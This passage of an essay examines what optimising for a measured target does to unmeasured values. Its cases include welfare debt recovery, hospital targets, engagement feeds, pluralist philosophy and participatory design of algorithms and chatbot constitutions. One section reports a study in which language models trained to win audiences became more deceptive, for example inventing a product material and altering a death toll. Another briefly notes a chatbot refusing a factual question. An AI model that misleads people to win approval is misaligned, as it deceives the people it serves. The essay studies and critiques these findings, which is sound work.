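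3. El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers had thought.
4. A further model compared the new pitches with the product descriptions and flagged misrepresentation.

El and Zou did the same with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. They told the models to stay truthful. The table shows the results for text feedback.

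| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

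Deception increased in five of the six rows. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description named no material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

El and Zou's headline figures make the effect look larger and neater than it was. They correctly report that Qwen produced 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, but this was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. They also set a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 per cent gain came from training Llama on winning pitches alone, and its deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent.

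Success and deception did not always increase together either. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better. Llama's posts won more attention and became more accurate.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded people. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained versions, so some of the changes may have come from the training itself, regardless of what it rewarded.

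The simulated customers saw only the pitches. They never received the product, asked for a refund or left a bad review, so sellers faced no penalty for lying. Many real sellers have customers who do all three, and are also subject to laws against deceptive marketing. The simulations are reasonable evidence about what happens when audiences can't check a claim, as with much political and news content, but weaker evidence about shops that depend on returning customers.

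### Attention that people endorse

A reader may click on something and then wish it hadn't caught their attention. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what holds users' attention on Twitter (now X) with what they say they want to see. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each. One contained the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on predictions of what the user would reply to, share or linger over. The other contained the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The researchers showed users all the posts in random order and asked, for each post, whether they wanted to see more like it.

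The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in chronological order, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. After reading them, users felt worse about the other side. Users preferred the chronological selection of political posts by 0.18 standard deviations, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Optimising for engagement therefore gave users political posts that they said they wanted less.

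Across all posts, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement was a tolerable measure of what they wanted to read overall, but a poor one for political posts.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same posts, about twenty per user, by what users said they wanted. The resulting feeds contained less anger and hostility. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore leave people with fewer opposing views. When the researchers added a second value to the ranking, by breaking ties in favour of posts without political hostility, they greatly reduced hostility without this side effect.

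The volunteers were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people don't normally rate twenty posts in a row when they read a feed. People may also overstate how much they want edifying posts. It is unclear how long the effects on readers last. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over up to three months.

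### Fair individual treatment

In 2015, the Australian government set up a scheme, later known as "robodebt", to recover welfare overpayments. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review. Previously, officials had used a computer to find mismatches between the income people reported and their tax office records, and staff had then investigated each case, but the new system skipped the investigation.

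1. It treated every mismatch as an overpayment.
2. It sent the person a letter demanding the money back.
3. Anyone who disagreed had to prove that they owed nothing, in some cases for payments up to seven years old.
4. If the person did not reply, the system passed the case to a private debt collector.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Someone who works half the year and is unemployed for the other half may earn a respectable annual income and still have been entitled to every payment they received.

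By 2019, the scheme had supposedly identified more than 734,000 overpayments worth 2 billion Australian dollars. But the government had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had been entitled to their benefits. Parliamentary reviews criticised "a fundamental lack of procedural fairness" and described the trauma, stress and shame of those affected. If officials judged the scheme by the total value of the debts it raised, false debts made it look more successful.

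A more accurate system would have spared most of these people, so robodebt was partly a failure of measurement. But greater accuracy would not have resolved the whole complaint, because even someone who owed money had reason to object to a system that presumed the debt and left them to disprove it. Tasioulas had a similar worry about automated judges.

The scheme's designers reasonably hoped that removing human judgement would also remove human bias. The scheme was a disaster, and it shows how easily an organisation can save money by no longer having staff examine individual cases. One scheme cannot show how often automation makes administration less fair, particularly since the staff who used to investigate must have made mistakes too.

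### Health under a waiting-time target

A crude target can also do a great deal of good, even where a critic of targets would expect rushed and careless treatment. From 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a requirement later lowered to 95 per cent. Managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

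Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target shortened the affected waits by 21 minutes. They also found that doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and that mortality fell by 14 per cent. After examining how ill the patients were and how crowded the hospitals were, they concluded that shorter waits had saved the lives. Their method relies on the unusual number of patients who leave just before the four-hour limit, so it needs a good estimate of when those patients would have left without the target, which nobody could observe.

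The target distorted medical decisions, and some patients probably took up hospital beds they did not need. But prompt treatment also improved survival, which was not part of the target.

### What the damaged values share

In most of these cases, somebody could have measured the value that suffered but had no reason to. This does not fit well with critics' frequent suggestion that optimisation destroys whatever is hard to measure. Participants in the Bonn experiment knew what would happen to the mouse. Milli and colleagues measured what readers wanted with a single question, and Australian officials had been checking individual debts for years before the government decided to stop. A parent's sense of obligation is hard to measure, but the evidence that it was damaged is also the most disputed.

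Slowness is no better an explanation of which values suffer. The mouse died soon after the sale, and late parents inconvenienced the teacher the same afternoon. However, most of these studies lasted minutes or weeks, so they could not have detected damage that takes a generation, like the decline of the German forests. They therefore can't show whether slow harms are especially dangerous.

The idea that a price changes how people see a good explains at most the day-care centres, and the survey and the vaccination studies suggest it may not explain even those. Robodebt and the Twitter feed involved no price that could have had this effect. None of the experiments tested Raz's claim about friendship and money or Nguyen's about value capture, so these studies don't support either claim, though both may be right.

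The best of the usual explanations is that harm falls on those with little power. The mouse, the leprosy patient and the children waiting for vaccines could not object. Welfare claimants had to fight a government department, and the fines went to the owners, not to the teachers who stayed late. But the victims in the experiments were powerless because the experimenters chose victims who couldn't object. Lack of power is also not enough to produce harm. Emergency patients have very little control over a hospital, but they gained from the four-hour target.

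The same value can suffer in one setting and do well in another, so the evidence does not support a general list of vulnerable values. Truthfulness declined in most of El and Zou's simulations but improved in one. Concern for others collapsed in one laboratory market but was stronger near markets in Ethiopia. Researchers and journalists also tend to study dramatic cases, which makes damage look more common than it is.

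In most of the cases where the damage seems real, somebody could raise the score or earn a little more by sacrificing the omitted value, and the people harmed could not stop them. Debt recovery became cheaper when nobody investigated, and claimants could do little about it. Emergency departments, by contrast, met much of their target by seeing patients sooner, which was good for them. To predict what a new target will damage, people therefore need to know the easiest way for staff to meet it and who would be harmed if they did.

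## Whether pluralism rules out governing by a single scheme

A single scheme orders a whole society, or every public decision, by one value or formula, whereas England's four-hour target applied to one hospital department. Berlin thought that the plurality of values ruled out any single scheme. But some economists and philosophers argue that a government with consistent principles will end up following a single formula, whether or not anyone has written it down.

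### Berlin against final harmony

Berlin blamed the "slaughter of individuals on the altars of the great historical ideals" above all on the belief that everything people value must in the end be compatible, so that every human conflict has a final solution. People who feel certain of reaching that solution may think any sacrifice on the way is justified. His argument against them has four steps.

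1. Ends that people value for their own sake conflict, as justice does with generosity, or loyalty to a friend with loyalty to a country.
2. No society can therefore realise every such end in full.
3. Nobody can justify sacrificing people by promising a society that does.
4. Because people have to choose between ends, they have reason to value the freedom to choose.

The third step is a good answer to revolutionaries who promise paradise, but not to a planner who never believed in harmony. An official who uses cost-benefit analysis to put a road through a forest expects to lose the forest and has counted that loss as a cost. To object to that official, Berlin needed the further claim that people cannot grade all values on one scale. He made it in the same lecture, complaining that such a scale would turn moral decisions into something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". The small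 improvement argument supports this claim, but it shows only that some options have no ranking.

Faith in harmony doesn't always lead to tyranny either. Berlin counted Locke and Adam Smith among the philosophers who thought human interests could harmonise, and both wanted the state to leave a large area of private life alone. He also objected to inflexible standards more generally, because people sooner or later change in ways nobody foresaw, and rulers with a fixed scheme then have to force them to fit it.

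### From many values to liberty

Berlin wrote that pluralism "entails" a measure of negative liberty, an area in which people can act without interference from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he usually meant a looser connection, and his argument relies on the extra assumption that making one's own choices is central to being a moral agent. A pluralist need not accept that assumption. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen held a view much like Berlin's and combined it with a conservative critique of Mill's liberalism.

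The political theorist William Galston defended the argument from pluralism to liberty in more detail. He argued that if the goods in different lives are incommensurable, there is a strong presumption in favour of letting people live as they choose, provided they do not harm others. Richard Arneson replied, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, that incommensurability creates no such presumption.

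Suppose a town must decide whether shops may open on Sundays. Opening them would increase liberty, while closing them would protect a shared day of rest. If neither value outranks the other, a council that closes the shops has made no mistake about values. Liberty is one of the competing goods, so the fact that goods compete is no reason to prefer it.

Pluralism removes one common reason for coercion. Rulers have often forced people into a way of life because they thought it was the only right one, and if no single life is best, they were wrong. But this doesn't help the shopkeepers, because the council never claimed that they were living badly. To defend them, a liberal needs another premise, such as a general presumption that coercion needs a good reason, and a monist can adopt that presumption too.

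John Gray accepted pluralism and concluded that liberals should stop claiming universal authority for their philosophy. George Crowder once argued that liberalism follows from pluralism alone, but he now thinks it follows only under modern conditions. This narrower claim is more plausible because people in a modern city already rank values differently, and a government would need a great deal of force to impose one ranking on them all.

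Even if Gray is right, some regimes are better than others. Derek Parfit, writing in the Times Literary Supplement in 1991, objected that Gray had confused incommensurability with incomparability. Two societies can be roughly equal, with neither better than the other, while both are clearly better than a third. A liberal democracy and a traditional monarchy that treats its subjects decently might be roughly equal in this sense, but a police state would be worse than either.

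Leo Strauss and Arnaldo Momigliano thought Berlin's pluralism amounted to relativism, which would leave him no basis for condemning the police state. Berlin answered that all human beings share some basic values, and that this explains why they can agree that slavery and the Nazi gas chambers were wrong. He also held that "the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering." This rule comes from his concern for human beings, since pluralism alone cannot explain why any one obligation should come first.

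### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published what is probably the best argument for a single formula. It doesn't depend on values ultimately harmonizing or on any particular theory of what makes a life go well. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate it with an example about fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It assumes that the moral ranking of prospects and the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person both obey expected utility theory. This requires the rankings to be complete and transitive, and to meet two further conditions.

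- *Independence*: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third into both does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem also assumes *ex-ante Pareto*. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

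Suppose Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and both like bananas most and coconuts least.

1. Score each person's good from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, its utility for her is 0.6. Let a strawberry have a utility of 0.8 for Bob.
2. Score moral value from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.
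3. Imagine a joint toss of a coin. Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
4. Imagine a split toss. Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
5. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. By ex-ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good.
6. Two coconuts score 0. The value of giving both people the fruit they like must therefore equal the value of doing so for Ann alone plus the value of doing so for Bob alone.

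Ex-ante Pareto implies that giving only Ann an apple is worth 60 per cent as much as giving only her a banana. If Ann's banana and Bob's banana each add half a point to the moral scale, Ann's apple and Bob's strawberry together score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. In general, one prospect is better than another exactly when its weighted sum of utilities is higher.

Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not be amounts of well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have five units of well-being, their total utility is 4.47, but if one has ten units and the other has none, it is 3.16. Adding up utilities then favours the equal split, although total well-being is the same. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

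In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory offered one, so the dispute is mostly about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) reach a weighted sum of well-being differently, by starting with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. They have to assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions.

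This dispute doesn't help pluralists much, because utilitarians and prioritarians both end up with one formula. Pluralists do better to question the theorem's assumptions. It assumes completeness, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks that some careers or policies can't be ranked against each other.

Ex-ante Pareto is also open to doubt. After the joint toss, Ann and Bob both do well or both do badly, while after the split toss one of them always does badly. Someone who thinks equality is good in itself will prefer the joint toss and, as Greaves notes, has a principled reason to reject ex-ante Pareto. Hussain's two physicists may be another counterexample, since each had the same chance of a post under the rules that made them rivals. But anyone who rejects ex-ante Pareto has to accept that a prospect can be better overall without being better for anybody.

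### A little more welfare for everyone

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a simpler result they published in 2001. A standard for judging policies is welfarist if it depends only on how well off each person is. They proved that anyone who uses a continuous standard that is not welfarist must, in some possible case, prefer a situation that is worse for everyone.

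One of their examples is the principle that the punishment should fit the crime. Suppose the government of a two-person society adds up both members' welfare, then adds ten points if punishments fit the crimes.

| State | Welfare of each person | Punishments fit | Total welfare | Government's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Yes | 100 | 110 |
| B | 50 | No | 100 | 100 |
| C | 51 | No | 102 | 102 |

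1. Everyone is equally well off in A and B, but the government ranks A higher. Any standard that is not welfarist must separate some pair of states like this.
2. C is the same as B except that everyone has a little more of something they want.
3. Because the standard is continuous, a small enough addition cannot close the gap between A and B. The government therefore still ranks A above C.
4. Both people are better off in C than in A.

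Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that the proof does not cover every departure from welfarism. Two countries might each consider only welfare but choose different formulas for combining it, for reasons unrelated to welfare. Kaplow and Shavell agreed, but replied that people who believe in merit or fitting punishment want their own society to act on those principles. Their reply is fair, because hardly anyone who cares about just punishment would be satisfied if it only made one country's formula differ from another's.

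A pluralist can accept the result. Ross's two universes, with equal pleasure but different amounts of virtue, are a pair like A and B. Anyone who agrees with Ross and gives virtue a definite weight should be willing to give up a little of everyone's pleasure for more virtue. This trade seems odd if nobody benefits, but Ross thought virtue was good whether or not it gave anyone pleasure.

Another option is to give up continuity and use fitting punishment only to rank states with equal total welfare. C then ranks above A, as the Pareto principle requires. But exact ties are so rare that fitting punishment would hardly ever affect the ranking.

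Pluralists who reject completeness can use both of the table's last two columns. Suppose one state is better than another if and only if it scores at least as high in both columns and higher in one. A is better than B, but A and C are unranked, because C has more total welfare and A has the higher government score. Someone who ranks states this way will never call a state better when it is worse for everyone, but they still violate the Pareto principle because they don't rank C above A.

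The best reply is to ask what welfare covers. If it includes everything people care about, then both members of the society prefer C even after considering how much they value fitting punishments, and it is hard to see whom the government would serve by choosing A. But no government has a measure that broad, which would also have to count friendship, fairness and quiet streets.

If welfare means only income or pleasure, both people might prefer A even though it gives them slightly less welfare, because they care more about living under just laws. A Pareto principle that ignored this preference would have little appeal. The result therefore gives some support to an ideal measure that includes everything people want, but hardly any to the measures governments actually use.

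### When nobody is sure what to maximise

Even someone who is certain that there is one right thing to maximise may not know what it is. Holden Karnofsky raised this problem in 2022 in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He was writing about effective altruism (EA), a movement he belonged to, whose members try to do as much good as they can. Maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, and Karnofsky thought this a terrible idea for anyone who was not really sure they had chosen the right thing.

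Effective altruists cannot define or measure the good they want to maximise, and they disagree about what it is. Some think that the more people there are in the distant future, the better, while others think almost the opposite. If both groups pursued their goals without restraint, they would be enemies.

Karnofsky also worried that if 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians decided that their theory supported honesty and 20 per cent decided that it did not, the community would be unusually untrustworthy. Honesty works better when most people practise it, so the dishonest minority might give the others a reason to reconsider being honest.

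One reply is that a competent maximiser would foresee all this and be honest anyway. Karnofsky agreed that honesty would probably serve most of the goals effective altruists might have. But he doubted the argument would convince enough people to prevent the damage, and pointed out that spreading a goal widely can be bad for the goal. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided these problems because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values. A commenter agreed that integrity mattered but thought the wish to be liked and to live a normal life already pushed effective altruists strongly towards moderation.

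Monists can accept Karnofsky's argument, because they too have reason to distrust an imperfect measure of the one value they believe in. That reason would weaken as the measure improved, but a pluralist would object to governing by even a perfect measure of a single value.

### Goods that should not buy one another

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that different goods call for different principles of distribution, which depend on what each good means to the people who share it. An essay in The New York Review of Books lists some of the principles he found in his own society: medicine should go to those who need it, punishment and honours to those who deserve them, and higher education to the talented, while skill and luck in the market determine wealth.

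Walzer mainly wanted to stop people from using success in one sphere to get ahead in all the others. A rich woman may own a better car than her neighbour, but her money should not buy her an acquittal, extra votes or a university place for her son. Walzer called this separation of spheres "complex equality". He preferred it to giving everyone the same amount of money, because people would soon trade their way back to inequality, and a state strong enough to keep correcting this would attract anyone who wanted to monopolise power.

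He expected a society with separate spheres to have many small inequalities, with different people ahead in each. In *Against "Complex Equality"*, Arneson (1990) objects that the same people might come first in every sphere, and by a wide margin. Someone clever, healthy and charming could fairly win a university place, a high salary and an election.

The meanings people share may also be unjust. Arneson cites Andrew Walder's research on Chinese factories, where party officials rewarded politically loyal workers with scarce consumer goods. Walder's interviewees said workers did not generally consider this illegitimate. In *The Limits of Complex Equality*, Mullenix (1984) argues that Walzer took too little account of social diversity and gave no clear method for resolving conflicts.

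Arneson is right that separate spheres do not guarantee equality, and custom is a poor way to decide where their boundaries lie. But many boundaries are worth keeping for other reasons. For example, if people could sell their votes, the rich would have more say in elections, regardless of what voting has traditionally meant. Boundaries also limit the damage from mistakes. If money can't buy verdicts, an unfair distribution of income need not make trials unfair too.

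Separate spheres do not remove the need for trade-offs, though. A government that distributes medicine by need and university places by talent still has to decide how much to spend on hospitals and how much on universities. Neither principle determines the split, so officials have to compare health with education at least roughly.

### Pluralism as a scheme of its own

If a ministry ranked every town by the diversity of its ways of life, pluralism would become another index, and a town could raise its score by paying for a monastery that nobody wanted to join. A more plausible danger is that a government might treat free choice as the supreme value and force it on communities that care more about tradition or obedience.

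Berlin thought other values should sometimes override liberty. He supported compulsory schooling and a ban on public executions, and accepted that both restricted freedom. In a letter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that no culture should be allowed to crush another and that "Fanaticism should always be resisted." These principles leave most questions about how to live open, so they are not a single scheme. But whoever decides who counts as a fanatic has a good deal of power over other people's values.

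Berlin thought that people could understand the values of very different cultures because those values all fell within a common "human horizon". Someone who worshipped wood simply because it was wood would be outside it. Understanding a value does not mean tolerating everything people do for it. A pluralist can understand a conqueror's love of glory and still help to stop the conquest. But the horizon depends on a shared human nature, so it gives little guidance on how to treat beings with a different nature, or descendants whose nature has changed.

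Carlsmith considers future generations in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis feared that one generation would gain the power to choose the values of everyone who came after it. He wrote that parents who pass on a morality they believe is objectively true are like old birds teaching young ones to fly, while people who instill whatever values they find useful are more like poultry-keepers.

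Carlsmith thinks advanced AI might give the present generation something like this power. Pluralism and tolerance are part of his answer, but he does not think they are enough. Even if everyone alive took part in a democratic decision about the values that guide the future, they might be a tiny minority of those the decision affected.

Lewis thought that only belief in an objective morality could keep influence over future generations' values from being tyranny. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously but objects that Lewis never properly considers that there may be no objective morality. Leaving everything to chance would not necessarily be more tolerant, since developers who thought only about short-term profit would still shape AI systems' values. People who are unsure which values should guide the future have a reason to prefer decisions that later generations can reverse.

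## Designing systems with the people they affect

Most of the people whom a new ranking, benefit rule or AI system will affect are already alive, so its designers can consult them, as they cannot consult later generations. Inclusive design means involving those people in deciding what a system or institution should do. There are two quite different reasons to do this.

Designing a system with the people it affects may reveal omitted values before anyone fixes a measure. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) imagines researchers writing an algorithm for a food bank to give the most food to the most people. Their program hands out all the day's food and serves as many people as possible, but it gives everyone the smallest possible portion except the last person, who gets everything left over. The program succeeds by the researchers' measure, but people who had queued at the food bank could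 have told them what was wrong. Young, in *Participatory AI*, similarly argues that affected people can direct developers to problems found on the ground. Involving them early also matters because, as *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026) observes, marginalised communities often have little power to address a technology's harms until after they occur.

The other reason is that taking part may be valuable in itself. Suppose three adult children choose a care home for their father without asking him. Even if they pick the one he would have picked, he has grounds for complaint.

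A monist who cares only about well-being can accept the first reason, because affected people often know what makes their lives go badly. But if experts could find the same omitted values more efficiently, the first reason would favour leaving the job to them. The second reason would still require giving affected people real influence, so asking the father for his opinion after signing the contract would not satisfy it.

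### Cardboard computers and a camera on a plaza

According to *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their jobs. In this approach, researchers and users share control over what a technology will do. In UTOPIA, the best-known early project, Swedish and Danish researchers began working with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union in 1981 on computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. The union feared that its members would lose their skills or jobs to new systems, and it wanted tools that would help skilled typographers produce good pages.

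The researchers first drew formal diagrams of the work, which meant little to the typographers. They then built mock-ups from cheap materials, including an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". The typographers acted out page layout with these props, noticed what they couldn't do, and changed the props. The group turned what it had learned into requirements for a real system, and the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet tried out equipment that drew on these requirements.

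UTOPIA is good evidence that workers can contribute to a technical design if they have something to handle, but much weaker evidence that their participation saved the craft. The project had no similar newspaper for comparison, and desktop publishing soon let journalists and designers lay out many pages themselves. A tool that suits the workers cannot protect them if a competitor uses a cheaper one. The choice of partner also favoured one group, because journalists, who had their own interest in who controlled the page, belonged to other unions.

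Many of the people a system affects have no union and may never use the system. In the 1990s, Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design, which tries to consider them through three kinds of investigation.

- *Conceptual*: designers work out whom the system will affect, directly or indirectly, and which values are at stake.
- *Empirical*: they interview, survey or observe those people to learn what they care about and how they behave.
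- *Technical*: they study how particular features support or harm those values, and redesign the features.

Designers go back and forth between the three kinds of investigation. In one of Friedman's projects, researchers gave people in windowless offices a large screen showing live video of the plaza outside. The conceptual investigation had identified the people crossing the plaza, as well as the office workers, as affected by the system. The researchers therefore surveyed 750 people crossing the plaza and found that women were more concerned about privacy than men.

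The project uncovered a value that designers would have missed by considering only the office workers' satisfaction, as the first reason for inclusion predicts. But it gave the passers-by no power over the camera. Lee and colleagues describe a later version of the method, for designing algorithms, in which designers interpret what people tell them and then make the trade-offs themselves. If the designers listen well, that may be enough to protect a value that would otherwise be missed, but people who only answer a survey have hardly taken part in the decision.

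### Sharing out donated food

Lee and colleagues wanted people to set the trade-offs directly. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose who received each donation by hand, sometimes handling more than 100 donations in a day, and often made the convenient choice. As a result, 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

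The study began with 23 participants drawn from the charity's staff, its volunteer drivers, its donors and the recipient organisations.

1. Earlier interviews had supplied a list of things people thought mattered. The researchers kept eight that came up often and had reliable data, including travel time, poverty in the area and the time since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and said which should get a donation. Software learned a model of that person's choices.
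3. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules. Fifteen then chose between the two, with ten preferring the learned model and five their own rules.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a recipient earned more points the higher it ranked. The participants decided how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave the staff 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.
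5. A member of staff saw the twelve highest-scoring recipients and made the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Staff's actual choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
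| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In simulations, the algorithm distributed food more equally and sent more of it to poorer areas without longer journeys. The comparison was with busy staff, however, not with an algorithm designed by experts. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality could have come from breaking the staff's habits. The shift towards poorer areas probably owes more to the participants' views, since random selection takes no account of poverty. But the charity wanted a fairer distribution before the study began, and an expert could have given poverty some weight too.

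The evidence that participation corrected a mistaken assumption is stronger. One staff member had thought that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models showed that some did, while others gave equal weight to the needs of the people receiving the food. She wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from volunteers who complained. Without the study, the charity might have given up some fairness to save driving time that many volunteers did not mind.

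Participants' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Another staff member prioritised poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs made her think about daily operations. She eventually chose the model based on the pairs. Either method alone would have made her values look more consistent than they were.

All the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made the process seem fairer. One volunteer lost some trust in the staff when she saw how little weight they gave to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. Everyone had volunteered for the study, and it had no comparison group of people who were left out. But the participants did more than report feeling included, because their models cast votes.

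The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explained that clients usually didn't know where the food came from and that the charity didn't have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Nearly all the participants were white, and all who reported their education had attended college. This is a serious gap, both because staff can report that clients are hungry but may not know what clients find humiliating about collecting the food, and because clients cannot have a say through someone they did not choose.

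Participation also took a lot of work. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour for four or five sessions, yet eight participants dropped out after the first few because their schedules or jobs changed. Unpaid projects are likely to attract mainly people with time to spare. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when organisers keep consulting people without tangible results.

The charity's later software gives staff the final say but seems to rely less on voting. Ridge wrote *People Over Algorithms* for Food Rescue Hero, the platform that grew out of the charity. She reports that the platform now suggests recipients partly by how long they have waited, and that the quarter of sites receiving the fewest collections have since doubled theirs. She does not mention WeBuildAI, so the improvement is not evidence for voting. *RescueLens* (2025) describes another tool, which uses a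 language model to sort volunteers' comments. In a test, it found 96 per cent of the problems volunteers had raised, and 71 per cent of the items it flagged were real problems. Organisers could use it to focus on the 0.5 per cent of donors responsible for over 30 per cent of the problems. The tool helps the charity to hear volunteers, but organisers decide how to respond to their complaints. According to UT Austin's *Current Projects*, researchers there are still looking for ways to use WeBuildAI on a larger scale.

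One of WeBuildAI's designers, Alexandros Psomas, later helped build a food allocator without stakeholder votes. Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *Automating Food Drop*, describe a system for lorry drivers in Indiana whose loads a shop has rejected. It finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less per person served. In simulations, the food banks' shares per person became nearly equal, while drivers travelled on average 12 per cent further than on their best route.

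An organisation that already cares about fairness can therefore improve it without asking everyone to vote. But Mertzanidis and colleagues assume everyone values food in the same way. Their measure would miss cases like one Ridge mentions, a place of worship where many people have particular dietary needs. The Indiana system does let a food bank refuse a load, so people can still correct some of its mistakes.

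### Rules for a chatbot

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried inclusive design with a much larger group. Anthropic trains its chatbots with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called its constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project asked the public for an alternative to the existing list, which Anthropic's staff had written.

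1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had caused problems in a pilot.
2. Each person voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add new ones. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
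4. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.
6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

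The cut-off score was 0.723, so a statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with would narrowly miss it, at 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising but also a kind of majority rule. The second description is only partly right, because the smaller group, about a third of the participants, could block a popular statement. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have the support of about 83 per cent of participants but score only 0.57. A minority of 2 per cent spread across both groups could not block a popular statement.

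About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. Anthropic's version opposed discrimination but did not specifically mention accessibility.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether both models rely on stereotypes when a question lacks enough information. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language. The public's model was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

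This is the best evidence from these AI projects that participation preserved a value otherwise lost. The public named a value that the experts' list had omitted, and the model's behaviour changed in the expected direction. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company later added a principle about respect for disability rights that came from this research. However, bias fell in every category, so the accessibility principle may not explain the drop in disability bias. An expert on disability could also have suggested the principle quickly.

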